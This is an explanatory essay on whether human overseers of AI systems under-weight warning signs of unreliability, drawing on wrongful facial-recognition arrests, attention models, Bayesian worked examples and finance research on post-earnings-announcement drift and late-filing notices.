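# Will human overseers under-weight visible warning signs of AI unreliability?

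## What does it mean to under-weight a warning about a source?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person review what an AI system produces or does, either before it takes effect or while there is still time to stop it. This overseer, such as a doctor reading a machine's diagnosis or a programmer looking over generated code, decides whether to accept, check or stop the system's work. Overseers cannot recheck everything, so they depend on warning signs, meaning information available to them that a source is less reliable than it would otherwise seem. Many such signs exist, including developers' published failure rates and disclaimers, the confidence scores that programs attach to their answers, and alarms from monitoring software. It is less clear whether people adjust to these signs as much as they should. Economists have studied a related question by observing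 how investors respond to public news, and psychologists have studied another by discrediting a source in the laboratory and asking people what they then believe.

In 2024 police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing a police detective in Florence, Kentucky, for relying on the match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the department's own policy treats a match only as an investigative lead, which cannot establish a suspect's identity by itself. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests resting on "nothing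 more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The allegations remain unproven, but if they are true, the detective gave no weight to a written warning in the department's own policy.

McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a similar problem in Florida, where officers treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of investigating them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. We can't work out from these cases how often detectives ignore the policy, because no lawsuit follows when a detective heeds it and drops a false match.

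Warnings to overseers come in three kinds. Labels and disclosures describe a system in general, such as the Florence policy, the notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes, or a developer's published failure rates. Other warnings concern a single output or action, such as a low confidence score beside an answer, or the text of a risky command in the box where a programmer must allow or refuse it. Dashboards and alarms report on a system over time, for instance in a chart of last month's errors. An overseer has to remember a label when it matters, whereas a warning on an output is already in view, and a dashboard helps only if the overseer opens it.

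### Four failures

The simplest explanation for an overseer carrying on as before after a warning is that they never saw it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI tool for classifying heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the tool had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. The warning sign was a run of bad answers, which is harder to spot than a printed notice. The gap between the two percentages also shows that how researchers measure noticing matters, because some people who don't mention a problem have noticed it, or can work it out once asked.

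An overseer may also see a warning and not change their beliefs at all. A detective might read the rule that a match is only a lead, assume it is a legal formality, and be as confident in the next match as in the last.

Under-weighting a warning means changing a belief or an action in the right direction, but by less than the warning justifies. The model in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) distinguishes this from failing to notice the warning. In that model, people notice a piece of evidence only if its strength passes a threshold, and they then register which of two hypotheses it favours but not how strongly. Such an overseer would know that a system had become worse but have little idea how much worse. If they then treated every warning as one of medium strength, they would respond too little to stronger warnings and too much to weaker ones. Augenblick, Lazarus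 and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, derive the same pattern from imprecise perception of how strong a signal is.

The last failure is to believe a warning fully and still act as before. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind that guides the intention to rely. People can rely on an AI more than they trust it because reliance also depends on such things as the wish to save time or reduce workload. On this account, over-reliance is acting on an AI output that one should have rejected or checked, whatever one thought of it. Sometimes the overseer has no good way to act on the belief. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out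 of the Loop* that interface messages urge users to "double-check" while the mechanisms for doing so are virtually absent.

### How much is enough?

To claim that someone changed a belief too little, one needs a figure for how much it should have changed. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for updating a belief on new evidence, provides that figure when the relevant rates are known.

Take a stream of items, which might be invoices or changes to a program, of which one in five is faulty. An AI checker sorts them into sound and faulty, and it is right 90% of the time on both sorts. The overseer wants to know the risk that an item is faulty although the checker has passed it as sound. Out of 1,000 items, 200 are faulty and the checker wrongly passes 20 of them; 800 are sound and it rightly passes 720. So 20 of the 740 items that it passes are faulty, a risk of 2.7%. In general, if *a* is the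 checker's accuracy,

risk = 0.2 × (1 − *a*) / [0.2 × (1 − *a*) + 0.8 × *a*].

Now the supplier sends out a notice that the checker's accuracy has fallen to 60%. The checker will pass 80 of the 200 faulty items and 480 of the 800 sound ones, so 14.3% of the 560 passed items will be faulty. Accuracy has dropped by a third, and the risk that a passed item is faulty has risen more than fivefold. The benchmark is 14.3%, the risk an overseer would estimate after using the notice fully.

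For people who use it less than fully, economists have a simple formula:

perceived reliability = usual reliability + *m* × (true reliability − usual reliability).

The attention weight, *m*, is the share of the warning that the person takes into account. At 0 they ignore it, and at 1 they see the system as it now is. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017), a survey of the economics of attention, shows that most models of attention are variants of this one. In these models, people cannot process all the information available to them, so they neglect some of it or use it only in part, and fall back on a default, the value that comes to mind without thinking. The formula above takes the system's usual reliability as that default. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025), which applies the same formula to separate features of a signal in its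 experiments, models the default as a weighted average of a person's experiences with similar problems. In its account, people also give more attention to features that vary a lot. If that carries over to oversight, a long spell of steady performance would do harm both by setting a high default and by making reliability seem not worth watching.

An overseer with *m* = 0.5 who reads the notice about the checker would perceive the checker's accuracy as 0.90 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.90), or 75%. Bayes' rule then gives a perceived risk of 7.7%, almost triple what it was before the notice. The overseer has noticed and believed the warning, and could honestly report being more worried than before.

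But suppose the rule is to inspect an item only when the risk exceeds 10%, which is sensible if a missed fault costs ten times as much as an inspection and inspections always find the fault. Every item that the checker passes carries the same risk, so the overseer inspects either all of them or none. An overseer who gives the notice full weight inspects all 560 passed items and catches 80 faults. One who gives it half that weight inspects none, the same as if there had been no notice. The notice changes what the overseer does only if *m* exceeds about 0.69. The average estimate in the studies that Gabaix collects is 0.44, and an overseer with that weight would put the risk at 7.0% and inspect nothing. Those studies concern such things as shoppers who overlook a tax or buyers who overlook the last digits of a car's mileage, so the average is not a forecast for AI oversight. Gabaix also finds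 that attention is higher where incentives are stronger.

The harm depends on where the threshold lies. If the rule were to inspect above 5%, the half-attentive overseer would do the same things as a fully attentive one, and the error in belief would do no harm. When the response can vary by degrees, as when a reviewer decides how many minutes to spend on a document, a partly heeded warning produces some extra care. But an overseer who must either accept or reject an output, or allow or refuse an action, can't respond partially.

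### When inaction is no mistake

Now suppose that a missed fault costs only five times as much as an inspection, so the threshold is now 20%. An overseer who has read the notice, believed it and correctly calculated the risk at 14.3% will inspect nothing and be right to, because 560 inspections would cost more than the 80 faults. The same reasoning can justify ignoring an alarm that is nearly always false. This overseer has made no mistake but behaves just like the four who did.

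| Overseer after the notice | Accuracy assumed | Risk assumed | Inspects above | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 90% | 2.7% | 10% | No inspection |
| Sees it, keeps the old belief | 90% | 2.7% | 10% | No inspection |
| Changes the belief too little (*m* = 0.5) | 75% | 7.7% | 10% | No inspection |
| Changes the belief fully, but not the action | 60% | 14.3% | 10% | No inspection |
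| Judges that checking costs too much | 60% | 14.3% | 20% | No inspection |
| Uses the notice fully | 60% | 14.3% | 10% | Inspects every passed item |

A record of decisions shows little about what the people making them knew or thought. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The record of approvals would look the same whether an officer had never heard of that figure, had discounted it, or had accepted it and approved the strike anyway. These cases need different remedies, because a more conspicuous notice would help, if at all, only an officer who hadn't heard the figure.

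Researchers have some ways to tell these cases apart. Gabaix lists tracking where people look and how long they spend, asking them what they know, comparing their choices with the best available choice, and observing how they respond to reminders. Reminders are especially informative because they contain nothing new for a person who has already taken the warning into account. If merely repeating the notice prompts the overseer to inspect, the earlier inaction probably wasn't a considered judgement that inspecting wasn't worthwhile. To separate belief from action, an experimenter can ask the person to estimate the risk and then watch how they act on that estimate.

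There is a harder problem, which is that partial adjustment can itself be correct. The benchmark of 14.3% assumes that the notice is true. An overseer who gives it only an even chance of being true should expect an accuracy of 75% and put the risk at 7.7%, the very figure that came from ignoring half of a true notice. Gabaix makes the point in general form. When a person receives a noisy signal of some quantity, the best estimate lies between the default and the signal, and the weight on the signal is

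*m* = (variance of the quantity) / (variance of the quantity + variance of the noise).

A low *m* may therefore result from an unreliable warning just as easily as from an overseer's failure to heed a reliable one. People often seem to doubt the quality of their information. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), which models Bayesian updating under such doubt, cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in their information. We can say that an overseer under-weighted a warning only if they had good reason to believe it, or if an experimenter had fixed its credibility and told them what it was.

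Bayes' rule can't be used to calculate how far a reader should update on a vague warning, such as a disclaimer that a model can make mistakes, because the warning gives no error rate. Someone who has seen the same disclaimer every day for a year learns nothing from seeing it again, so it would be unfair to score their indifference as *m* = 0. The formula also can't represent an overseer who overreacts and abandons a system that is still useful, because it confines *m* to values between 0 and 1. A study that fits the formula to data has to allow values above 1 to detect this error.

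### Why the evidence begins in finance

In an ordinary office, nobody writes down when an overseer learned of a warning or how much they changed their mind. A stock market comes close to recording both. A company publishes its profits at a known time, everyone can read them, and the share price then shows how investors respond. The price often keeps drifting in the direction of the news, which it would not tend to do if investors had used the news fully at once. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Limited Attention Does to Efficient Market Theory* summarises Alexander Nekrasov, Siew Hong Teoh and Shijia Wu's survey of more than 80 papers, which identifies this drift as the most prevalent market effect of limited attention. Inattentive investors take days to catch up with those who follow the news closely. The slow response can come from investors who do not track a company and from professionals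 with too many announcements to read at once.

Prices are limited as evidence about overseers because they combine many people's responses. If a price at first moves half as far as it should, every investor might be using half the news, or investors with half the money might be responding fully while the rest ignore it. Among overseers, these two patterns would let through very different numbers of faults. If every overseer has *m* = 0.5, nobody inspects anything and all 80 faults go through. If half of the overseers have *m* = 1, half have *m* = 0, and they share the items equally, the attentive half will catch about 40. An overseer working alone also has no other traders to finish the adjustment a few days later.

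## What happens to share prices when investors are distracted from public news?

Post-earnings-announcement drift, or price drift for short, is the slow movement of a share price after a company reports its profits. Ball and Brown documented it in 1968, and many economists have since read it as a sign that investors under-weight public news. Two studies from the 2000s tested that reading by checking whether prices responded more slowly when investors were probably distracted. One used Fridays, and the other used days when many companies reported at once. The Friday result is now in serious doubt, while the crowded-day result has held up better. Economists now disagree about whether drift still exists in the shares of larger companies.

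### How a drift study works

A researcher begins by measuring the earnings surprise, the gap between what the company earned and what people expected it to earn:

earnings surprise = (announced earnings per share − analysts' forecast) / share price.

If analysts expect a company whose shares trade at $50 to earn $1.00 a share and it reports $1.10, the surprise is 0.2% of the share price.

The researcher then measures the share's abnormal return, which is its return beyond what the market or comparable shares earned, over the first two days and again over the following weeks, usually for about three months. Individual share prices move for many reasons, so the researcher ranks thousands of announcements by surprise and compares the average abnormal returns after the best and worst news. Suppose the gap between these groups is 6 percentage points after two days and grows by another 4 over the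 next three months. Then 40% of the total response came late, which the researcher interprets as under-reaction.

A small initial price response doesn't by itself show that investors under-reacted. *Huge If True* (2026) models investors who are unsure how earnings translate into a company's value and whose optimal response to some surprises is weak. They resemble the overseer who rightly gives a doubtful notice half weight. If their weak response is right, the price should not keep moving in a predictable direction afterward, so a drift study needs to measure the price again later.

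DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, modeled how distraction should affect the response of share prices to earnings news. In their model, some investors see the news and the rest miss it, and the price is a weighted average of the two groups' expectations. More distraction therefore means a smaller first response and a larger later one, but the total stays the same because distraction only delays the adjustment. The delayed share of the response also gives a minimum for the share of investors who were distracted, because those who missed the news face more uncertainty and trade less aggressively, so they affect the price less than their numbers would suggest.

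### Fridays

DellaVigna and Pollet reasoned that the coming weekend distracts investors on Fridays. They compared 8,166 Friday announcements with 135,417 on other weekdays, all from the US market between January 1995 and June 2006. A one-day error in the date could put an announcement in the wrong group, so they checked a sample of dates against newswires and dropped the years before 1995, when errors were common.

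They found that share prices' immediate response to announcements was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. These figures summarise estimates ranging from about 13% to 17% for the immediate response and from 56% to 90% for the delayed one. In some versions of the test, the difference in the immediate response was not statistically significant. Trading volume around the announcement was 8% lower on Fridays.

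Little of the extra drift appeared in the first ten trading days, and it became clear only after about thirty. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise they have ignored an announcement until something else, such as later news about the company, makes them look at it again.

An earlier version of the study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), reports that 60% of the total response is delayed on Fridays, compared with 40% on other weekdays. These shares are a different quantity from the 70% increase in drift, but the two are consistent. If the response on an ordinary weekday is 100, with 60 arriving at once and 40 later, then on a Friday the immediate part falls by 15% to 51 and the later part rises by 70% to 68. The delayed share is then 68 out of 119, or 57%, which is close to the reported 60%.

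In this arithmetic, the total response also grows from 100 to 119. If distraction only postponed the response, drift should have grown by the 9 points missing at first, but it grew by 28. The mismatch is larger in the raw results for the most extreme surprises, where the first response was 0.88 percentage points smaller on Fridays and the later one was 4.62 points larger. DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledge that the total response was somewhat larger on Fridays, and they prefer the delayed share partly because it adjusts for this. But the Friday announcements seem to have differed in some way besides postponement.

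### Are the companies that announce on Fridays different?

Fewer than 6% of the announcements came on a Friday, and the companies that made them were smaller on average and had worse news. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, tested whether the weak response to Friday announcements was caused by the day or by the companies. They examined the response to every company that had ever announced on a Friday when it announced between Monday and Thursday. If Friday were the cause, the response on those days should have been normal, but these companies got a weaker response than other companies on every day of the week.

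They then compared Fridays with other days among these companies alone, and the difference disappeared. They report the same result for news of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. Vedrashko (2016), summarizing the work, likens the original comparison to a study of prostate cancer that mistakenly includes women.

Michaely (2013) had earlier described tests on earnings alone. The weak Friday response came entirely from announcements made after trading closed, and it vanished when the researchers compared each company with itself. The lower trading volume on Fridays was unrelated to earnings.

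DellaVigna and Pollet had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays, excluding those that almost never or almost always did. In this group the extra drift was larger than in the whole sample, but the shortfall in the first response was smaller. These results partly support the critics on the first response but not on drift.

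Researchers disagree about what the correction shows. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, state that in the United States it removes the Friday effect for every kind of news except earnings, whereas Michaely and colleagues report that it removes the effect for earnings too. In Australia, where companies must disclose important news continuously, Chapple and colleagues found no sign of Friday inattention.

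deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (in)attention and the strategic scheduling and timing of earnings announcements*, examined attention itself and did not find it lower on Fridays either. With the doubts about which companies announce on that day, this leaves the Friday study as weak evidence that distraction slows prices. They did find that earnings received less attention on busy days.

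### Crowded days

Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009), in *Driven to Distraction*, measured distraction by the number of other companies reporting on the same day. In the 2007 version of the paper, which covers 1995 to 2004, the median day had 71 announcements, and the busiest tenth of days had 290 or more. The researchers ranked announcements by how surprising they were and by how crowded the day was, then compared those made on the most crowded days with those made on the quietest.

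The table compares the results for crowded days with those for Fridays. Each figure is the difference in abnormal return between companies with the best surprises and those with the worst. The later period ends 75 trading days after the announcement in the Friday study and 61 days after it in the crowded-day study.

| Day of announcement | Gap over the first two days | Further gap over the later period |
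|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 6.59% | 5.14% |
| Friday | 5.71% | 9.76% |
| Quietest tenth | 7.07% | 2.81% |
| Most crowded tenth | 5.67% | 7.41% |

About 28% of the response came late on quiet days, compared with about 57% on crowded days. Larger companies tend to report on crowded days, so Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated the comparison controlling for company size, the number of analysts, the day of the week and other differences. The first response was still about 20% less sensitive to the surprise on the most crowded days, and the later response was more sensitive. Trading volume also rose less on those days.

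In these adjusted results, the total response over the whole period did not vary with crowding, as postponement predicts. The Friday results fall short of that prediction. The steady total also answers the suggestion that earnings reported on crowded days are less informative, since less informative news should produce a smaller total response. Crowding can't explain the Friday effect, because Friday was the least crowded day of the week, averaging 69 announcements against 152 on Thursdays.

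Drift did not rise steadily from the quietest days to the busiest. A trading strategy that bought the busy-day drift and sold the quiet-day drift earned 0.86% a month, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

Competing news seemed to distract investors more when it came from a different industry. Hirshleifer and colleagues sorted companies into broad industries and counted announcements from the same industry separately from the rest. When they tested each count alone, more announcements of either kind weakened the first response. When they tested the two together, only news from other industries had a significant effect, and only that news increased drift. A likely reason is that a report from one internet company, unlike a report from a bank, leads investors to look at other internet companies, which offsets some of the distraction.

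Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, studied 50 heavily traded US shares and found a related spillover. The market index was more likely to jump when many companies announced together, even after accounting for the announcing companies' own weight in the index. They take this to mean that the spread of information outweighs distraction. But their result concerns the whole market, and investors could still neglect the details of a particular company's report on a busy day that moves the index.

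Crowding clearly weakened the first response to good surprises but made no significant difference to the first response to bad ones, which matters when applying the result to warnings. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest an explanation that is peculiar to markets. Small investors can buy any of thousands of shares but mostly sell only those they already own, so a striking announcement tends to attract buyers whether the news is good or bad. After bad news, these buyers hold the price up. If a crowded day distracts them, the price may fall faster, which offsets the slower response of everyone else.

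### When do companies release bad news?

In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, a manager who wants a high share price now will release sufficiently bad news when many investors are distracted, because investors then respond less. This timing doesn't help a manager who cares only about the long-run price, which is the same either way.

The 2005 version of their study found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' forecasts, and that abnormal returns around them were half a percentage point lower. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, traced the deliberate timing to Friday evenings, when the worst news came out and was followed by the largest drift. Companies that announced on Friday evenings were less likely to hold conference calls with investors, and insiders later traded in the direction of the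 news. So the researchers who rejected Friday inattention still think some managers try to exploit it.

Releasing bad news on a Friday may not work as well as managers expect. deHaan and colleagues also found that companies did this, but that share prices fell when the market learned a company would report on a Friday. Investors seem to have treated the choice of day as a warning. The researchers found that companies released bad news on busy days and after trading hours too, when attention really was lower.

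The practice of releasing bad news on Fridays or outside trading hours does not appear everywhere. Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023) found no such tendency among large companies in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan.

Timing can also affect how many people a safety warning reaches. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of health regulators' alerts about newly discovered drug side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and the alerts were 12% to 51% less likely to receive any news coverage. These figures measure how widely the alerts spread, not how doctors who read them responded, so they are more relevant to an overseer who never sees a warning than to one who sees it and adjusts too little.

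### Could drift come from risk or trading costs?

Investors who buy after good news and sell after bad news might earn higher returns because they bear extra risk. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller, 2026) finds that portfolios built to capture drift in share and bond prices are very likely sources of "priced risk", meaning that exposure to whatever moves those portfolios helps explain why some assets earn more than others. The paper also calls these sources behavioural, so its result does not clearly favour either risk or slow learning as the explanation.

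Earlier evidence counts against a pure risk explanation. Bernard and Thomas found that much of the drift occurs around the company's next earnings announcements (recounted in Kettell, McInnis and Zhao, 2022, *Why Has PEAD Declined Over Time?*). A good quarter is often followed by another, and the price tends to rise again when it is, as though investors had not seen the connection. A risk explanation would also have to account for why the same surprise is followed by a larger return when other companies happen to report on the same day.

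Trading costs are a more serious alternative explanation. In *Liquidity and Post Earnings Announcement Drift*, Chordia, Goyal and colleagues calculated what an investor would earn by buying shares after good earnings surprises and selling them after bad ones. The strategy returned 0.04% a month in the shares that are easiest to trade and 2.43% in the hardest, where trading is expensive. Trading costs would have taken 70% to 100% of the profits.

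Kettell and colleagues explain that such costs may stop well-informed traders from correcting a price that inattentive investors have left too low or too high, or may produce drift even when no investor is inattentive. If a share is worth 2% more than its price and buying it costs 3%, even an investor who understands the news perfectly won't buy it. Similarly, an overseer may read the notice, work out the risk correctly and decide that checking isn't worth it.

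Drift alone therefore can't show that anyone under-weighted the news. The crowded-day study is better evidence because it compares announcements made on days with more and less competing news. Trading costs could explain its result only if they rose on crowded days. A similar explanation is that the professionals who correct prices run short of money when many companies report together. Hirshleifer and colleagues reply that these professionals are most active in large, easily traded shares, so a shortage of money should slow the price response most in those shares. They found weak evidence that crowding instead has more effect on small companies.

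### Does drift still exist?

Martineau argued in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (2022) that drift had largely disappeared from the US market. He separated microcaps from other companies. Microcaps are worth less than the company at the 20th percentile of the New York Stock Exchange, and they make up most listed companies but only about 3% of the market's value.

Martineau sorted earnings announcements from 1984 to 2019 into ten groups by how far earnings departed from analysts' forecasts. Among the larger companies, moving up one group added 0.2 percentage points to the return around the announcement in 1984–1990 and 1.2 points in 2016–2019. Moving up one group also added 0.3 points of drift, the later price response, in the earliest period, but since 2006 good surprises have not predicted higher returns afterwards. For microcaps, drift lasted until about 2015.

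His method shows why other researchers can still find drift. When he pooled all 36 years, drift in the larger companies was highly significant, even though it had been absent for more than a decade. The result also depends on how a study measures earnings surprise. Many studies compare a company's earnings with those of the same quarter a year earlier, which lets them include companies that no analyst follows, most of them microcaps.

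Two papers accepted by journals in 2025 conflict with Martineau's findings. One is Dickerson and colleagues' study of priced risk. The other, Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang's *News Diffusion in Social Networks and Stock Market Reactions* (2025), reports that share prices of companies in socially well-connected counties respond more strongly to earnings news at first and drift less afterward. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's argument that the disagreement comes largely from how each study measures drift and whether it includes microcaps.

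| Study | What it tests | Microcaps |
|---|---|---|
| Martineau | Whether a surprise relative to analysts' forecasts predicts a share's later return, period by period | Tested separately |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Whether the returns on a drift portfolio help explain returns on many shares and bonds | Included |
| Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang | Whether drift differs with a company's place in social networks | Included |

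The portfolio that Dickerson and colleagues used also selects shares by how their prices moved around the announcement, whereas Martineau starts from the earnings figures. Subrahmanyam rebuilt that portfolio with data from 2001 to 2024. With all companies included, the t-statistic, which compares an estimate with its margin of uncertainty, was 2.18, just above the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. Without microcaps, it was 1.43. The evidence for drift among larger companies is therefore weak, but a t-statistic of 1.43 does not rule it out.

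Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang report a much higher t-statistic for drift, around 14, so chance is not the issue. Subrahmanyam objects that their results weaken after properly controlling for company size, and that the apparent effect of social connections may really be an effect of size. *Retail Investor Horizon and Earnings Announcements* (2025) also compares groups of companies, and finds that shares followed by long-horizon investors earned 2 to 3 percentage points more over days 2 to 75 than shares followed by short-horizon investors. A difference like this can persist even if the average across large companies is close to zero.

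Martineau has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether the typical large US company's share price still drifts after an earnings surprise, because he tests this directly and by period. The two distraction studies used announcements from 1995 to 2006, when the market responded more slowly than it does today.

The decline in drift doesn't necessarily mean that investors have become more attentive. Kettell and colleagues found that a company with unusually good or bad earnings is now less likely to repeat them in the next quarter, so investors who ignore what today's report implies are less surprised later. After they allowed for this change, the downward trend in drift fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They also found that drift in the first few days after an announcement had grown stronger. But their explanation doesn't account for the much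 larger first response that Martineau measured, since earnings that are less likely to last should, if anything, move prices less.

Much of the faster response probably comes from a small number of traders with very fast computers. Martineau points out that they can change the prices they offer as soon as news appears, without waiting for anyone to trade. Christensen and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2015, someone who waited ten seconds after an announcement before trading on the surprise could still earn an average of 0.80% per trade. From 2016 to 2020, even someone who traded at once could make no reliable profit after accounting for the gap between buying and selling prices. Few shareholders could have read an earnings report that quickly, so the price of a large company's shares can now be right before most of its shareholders have seen the news.

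## Do investors discount a source after a public sign that it is unreliable?

Investors seem to have made some allowance for most of the public signs of unreliability that economists have studied, but too little. These signs include a company's notice that its accounts will be late, an analyst's record of wrong forecasts, and the share of a company's profit that rests on estimates. Investors can use them to judge how far to trust an earnings report, or the analysts who forecast it, so they are closer than the report itself to a notice that an AI system has become less accurate. Late accounts give the clearest evidence, because the company announces the delay in a short public form on a known day. The other signs take work to extract, and investors who neglected them may have decided the work wasn't worth doing.

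### Late accounts

A US company that can't file its quarterly or annual accounts on time must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, within a day of the deadline. The notice automatically extends the deadline by five days for a quarterly report and 15 days for an annual one. Managers must explain the delay in the notice and tick a box if they expect to meet the extended deadline. The SEC treats a company that meets it as having filed on time, so a short delay carries almost no penalty.

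Bartov and Konchitchki (2017), in *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences*, studied 2,115 companies that gave notice for the first time that a financial report would be late, for accounts covering 2000 to 2008. From two days before the notice to two days after it, abnormal returns averaged -2.93% for late quarterly reports and -1.96% for late annual ones. Quarterly reports are simpler and need no audit, so a company that can't produce one on time probably has more serious problems. The larger fall for quarterly reports suggests that investors understood this.

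Prices then kept falling for almost nine months. From the third to the 182nd trading day after the notice, the average company's shares lost another 10.3% (11.3% after late quarterly reports and 9.4% after late annual ones). The paper's text gives about 13%, because Bartov and Konchitchki added the average falls in three successive 60-day periods. The 10.3% figure is the better measure of what a shareholder lost because it covers the same companies throughout.

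If the late-filing notice accounts for the whole decline, about 19% of the response came in the first few days. In the Friday study, about 60% of the response to ordinary earnings news came immediately. The late-filing result corresponds to an attention weight of roughly 0.2, well below the average of 0.44 in the studies that Gabaix collected.

Investors were also still learning bad news when the late accounts appeared. Prices fell another 1.17% in the five days around their release. The late filers earned poor returns on their assets for at least two more quarters, which investors could have expected from the notice.

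The size of the later fall depended heavily on the reason that managers gave for the delay.

| Reason for the delay | Return around the notice | Return over days 3 to 182 | Share of the fall that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting problems | −1.9% | −4.5% | 30% |
| Corporate events, such as staff turnover | −2.2% | −21.1% | 9% |
| Both of these | −5.0% | −16.7% | 23% |
| Unclear | −2.4% | −13.5% | 15% |
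| All late filers | −2.4% | −10.3% | 19% |

Bartov and Konchitchki think that investors respond more fully on the day to an accounting problem because it is easier to interpret. The last column fits that explanation, but investors also had less bad news to absorb in these cases, since companies that gave other reasons were less profitable in every quarter the researchers examined. When managers cited corporate events, the first fall was about the same as when they cited accounting problems, but the later fall was more than four times as large. Investors seem to have recognized that a late report was bad news without distinguishing mild cases from severe ones.

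### Did investors believe managers' promises?

Investors did better at judging the box on the form where managers say whether they will meet the extended deadline. Managers at 1,833 of the companies said they would, and 36% of these companies missed it. When the notice came out, before outsiders could know the outcome, share prices fell by 3.51% for companies that later broke the promise and by 1.72% for those that kept it. Bartov and Konchitchki conclude that investors "see through" false assurances. However, the difference was clearly more than chance in only one group, quarterly reports delayed by accounting problems, where prices fell by 4.75% for companies that broke the promise and by 0.53% for those that kept it.

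We can also calculate from their counts how informative a promise was. Among companies with a late quarterly report, 50% missed the extended deadline when managers had promised to meet it, compared with 59% when they had made no promise. The promise carried little information, and prices fell no less when managers made it. Among companies with a late annual report, the rates were 23% and 38%, so the promise was more informative. Prices for these companies fell by 1.69% with a promise and 3.77% without one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Investors relied on the promises roughly in proportion to how informative they were.

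This is evidence that investors do not take reassurance at face value. It is compatible with the later fall in prices, because judging whether a report will arrive in five days is much easier than judging how badly a company is doing.

### How solid is the later fall?

The direction of the later fall is more certain than its size. Late filers were already weak companies. About 44% had just made a loss, and 16% stopped trading on their exchange within two years for reasons other than a merger, compared with 7% of companies in general. Bartov and Konchitchki adjusted returns for market movements and for the usual returns on small, cheap and recently rising shares. They did not compare late filers with equally weak companies that filed on time, so some of the fall may reflect investors' slow learning about weak companies rather than the notice.

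Their measure of a normal return is also based on only 40 trading days per company, and any error in it accumulates over nine months. They counted companies delisted for poor performance as total losses, which could exaggerate the decline, although they report that excluding these companies did not change their conclusions. The 1.17% drop around the late accounts is less open to these doubts because it covers only five days.

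Trading costs may also have slowed the response, as they can in studies of price drift. The median company in the sample was worth $183 million, and betting against shares in such a small company can be expensive.

An earlier study by Alford and colleagues (1994) found little or no price response to most delays in filing annual reports. Bartov and Konchitchki point out that companies then mailed their late-filing notices to the SEC, so the public could not read them on the day they were sent. Investors who didn't react had not yet seen the notices, so they were not under-weighting them.

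### Analysts with poor records

Once a company reports its earnings, anyone with the data can see how wrong each stock analyst's forecast was. Investors usually compare the reported figure with the consensus, the plain average of all the forecasts, which gives analysts with poor records the same weight as those with good records. *Lured by the Consensus* (Michaely, Rubin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether investors allow for this difference in accuracy, using forecasts of annual earnings from 1992 to 2015. For each company and year, it split the analysts into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on each analyst's last forecast before the announcement.

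An analyst's record was a real but weak warning of future errors. Being in the more accurate half one year raised the chance of being there the next year by about four percentage points, from roughly 50%. The less accurate analysts made errors about 10% larger than the others did the following year. Analysts who had done well on most of the other companies they covered were also five percentage points more likely to do well on a given company. All of these differences are far smaller than a fall in an AI checker's accuracy from 90% to 60%.

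Nor should an investor always drop the less accurate forecasters. Analysts err in different directions, and averaging cancels some of their errors, so even a poor forecast can improve the average. Michaely and colleagues give the condition under which the accurate analysts' average beats the consensus, assuming that all the errors are independent:

*G* × (1 + *n* / *k*) < *B*.

*G* and *B* are the error variances of the accurate and less accurate analysts, *n* is the total number of analysts, and *k* is the number of accurate ones. If half of the analysts are accurate, *n* / *k* is 2, and dropping the others helps only if *B* is more than three times *G*. Across all companies with at least one accurate analyst, the accurate analysts' average forecast was 3.3% further from actual earnings than the consensus. It was closer than the consensus, by 1.2%, only for companies with at least four accurate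 analysts.

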